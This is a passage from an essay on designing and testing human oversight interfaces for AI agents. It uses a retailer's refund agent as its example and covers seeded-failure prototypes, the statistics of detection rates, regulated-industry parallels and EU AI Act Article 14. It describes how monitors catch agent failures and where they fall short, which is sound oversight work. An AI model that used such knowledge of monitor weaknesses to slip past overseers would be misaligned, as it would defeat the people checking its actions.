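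The list also has to cover actions. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people need more than a stop button and should be able to make a temporary exception, after which the system resumes by itself and makes clear that it has done so. For instance, an overseer who suspects a fault could hold all refunds above $100 for an hour while the agent continues to answer questions. Nobody would have to remember to switch refunds back on, but any unfixed fault would also return.

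The team could write all this as a user manual for the overseer. In one project that Kwan and Berry describe, a developer wrote a drawing program's manual before the program, and the customer made her revise it until there were 11 versions. The manual took almost five months instead of the planned two, but design, coding and testing then went so quickly that she still finished the project on time. This success also depended partly on prototyping, because the customer had already seen earlier prototypes.

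**Prototypes with seeded failures.** The team makes three rough layouts. The first puts the agent's message next to the bank's record, the second shows events on a timeline, and the third lists only discrepancies. The team fills them with traces from real runs of the agent and seeds failures from the hazard table among sound cases. Six overseers work through the cases and say aloud what they think has happened to each customer's money. Asking which layout they prefer is less useful, since preferences were a poor guide in the experiments with web agents.

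Suppose the word "pending" misleads a third of overseers into thinking that the bank has accepted a payment. If six people try the interface, there is a 91% chance that at least one will make this mistake. Six people are far too few to measure hit rates, but at this stage the team mainly wants to know why someone missed a failure.

The team revises the prototype by changing "pending" to "sent to bank, not yet accepted" and tests it on new cases. Overseers will also ask the team to remove information they don't use. For example, they may never have used the account holder's name, because none of their cases involved the wrong person. The hazard table records why the name is shown. Without that record, each revision could remove more of the information that is useful only in a rare failure. The team can still make the name less prominent, but it then has to include a wrong-person refund in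 the test cases and check that overseers catch it.

Changes should go the other way too. If overseers keep missing a double payment even when the total is on the screen, the requirement was too weak. The team might require a program to flag any total above the price of the order or, better where possible, change the payment system to refuse a second refund.

Once the design has settled, the team tests it on new failures chosen by someone who has not seen it, including some of kinds missing from the hazard table. New overseers use both the old and new interfaces, with different cases on each, and half of them start with each interface. As calculated earlier, detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 80% takes about 81 failures per interface. Twelve overseers could supply 84 if each reviews 70 cases per interface, seven of them failures. At a minute per case, this takes 28 hours of reading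 in total across both interfaces. One person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so a careful team would recruit a few more overseers.

The team should decide beforehand what counts as a pass, for example a hit rate of at least 80% with false alarms below 5%. It should also measure the hit rate separately for the kinds of failure that were left off the list. If overseers catch nine in ten of the listed failures but only two in ten of the others, the interface is good at revealing the failures its designers expected, and the team should not claim more for it than that. As in any test with so many seeded failures, hit rates will probably be higher than in real work.

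If the design fails and the team revises it, the next test needs new failures, because the team has already studied the old ones. Replacing them is tedious, and teams will be tempted to reuse the old set.

**Monitoring after release.** The retailer continues to seed failures and audit random cases. Whenever it learns of a real failure that an overseer missed, it replays the screen as the overseer saw it. If the evidence was absent, it should be added to the information requirements. If the overseer overlooked or misread the evidence, the layout or workload needs attention. If the overseer understood the problem but couldn't act, the cause lies in the available actions or the overseer's authority. The retailer should test again whenever the agent is updated, since the new version may fail in ways the old one didn't.

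This process is a proposal that combines separate findings. The student experiments support mixing the methods, and the arithmetic supports seeding. But to test the process directly, several teams would need to build oversight interfaces with and without it, and researchers would then need to count the failures that overseers catch with each interface.

### Nuclear control rooms and medical devices

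Two regulated industries already work in much this order. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews control-room designs with a guide called NUREG-0711. It expects designers to start by learning from operating experience, analysing the plant's functions and the operators' tasks, and identifying the human actions that matter most to safety. They then design and test the displays. Operating crews try the complete design in realistic scenarios on a simulator, and the plant keeps monitoring their performance once it is running.

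The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors for medical devices begins with how using a device could cause harm. Manufacturers identify critical tasks, meaning tasks that could seriously harm someone if a user does them wrongly or not at all. They try out early versions with users, revise them, and then test the finished design with people who represent its real users. The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group.

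A test of that size is good at finding common mistakes but often misses rare ones. With 15 participants, the chance of seeing a particular error at least once is 79% if one user in ten would make it, and 14% if one in a hundred would. Even if none of the 15 makes an error, the true rate could be as high as 18% at the usual 95% confidence. Manufacturers therefore can't rely on the count alone, and also have to examine why each error happened and what harm it could do.

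The retailer can borrow the order of work and, like these industries, concentrate on the tasks where a mistake does most harm. Other features transfer less well. A simulator can reproduce the physical laws that govern a power station, but a test environment for the refund agent needs customers who write the unexpected things that real ones do. A supplier can also replace the model behind an agent overnight, whereas the controls on a pump stay the same until the manufacturer changes them. Finally, usability tests of medical devices usually check whether people can operate the device correctly, while the retailer has to find out whether people notice when the agent has gone wrong. Its tests therefore need to mix deliberately inserted failures with cases the agent handled correctly.

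### What Article 14 leaves untested

EU law requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with suitable interface tools, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The assigned overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on the system's output.

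These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. It cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. Systems on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The retailer's refund agent probably isn't high-risk under these categories, but its designers could still use Article 14 as a list of abilities that an overseer needs.

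Article 14 is far too general for a team to build or test an interface against. It sets no hit rate, no limit on false alarms and no minimum time per case. This is understandable in a law that covers both exam grading and border control, and it leaves the details to providers and technical standards. A draft European standard on human oversight now exists. The German standards body DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) page gives the draft's publication date as 7 August 2026 and the deadline for comments as 7 October. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the draft contains requirements and guidance for organisations that supply AI systems in any sector.

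Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether there is a stop button and whether overseers have had training on automation bias. This is cheap, but an interface could satisfy every item while its overseers missed most failures. An auditor could instead watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs. Such tests need expertise and money, their results may not carry over to another setting, and it's unclear how often to repeat them. Langer, Lazar and Baum favor some combination of the two methods.

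The refund test above would take a few working days of overseers' time, so a company that runs thousands of cases a day has little excuse for skipping it. Such a test is harder to design for the many high-risk systems that have no equivalent of the bank's record. An auditor who seeds a missing payment knows the right answer, but experts may disagree about whether a rejected job applicant was treated fairly. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see the same difficulty in enforcing the duty on automation bias, since proving that an overseer relied too much on the AI often requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. They suggest that the standards should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

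Article 14's most concrete requirement covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds much less if both people see the same misleading screen. A regulator could test for this problem by giving pairs of reviewers some known false matches and counting how many both reviewers confirm.
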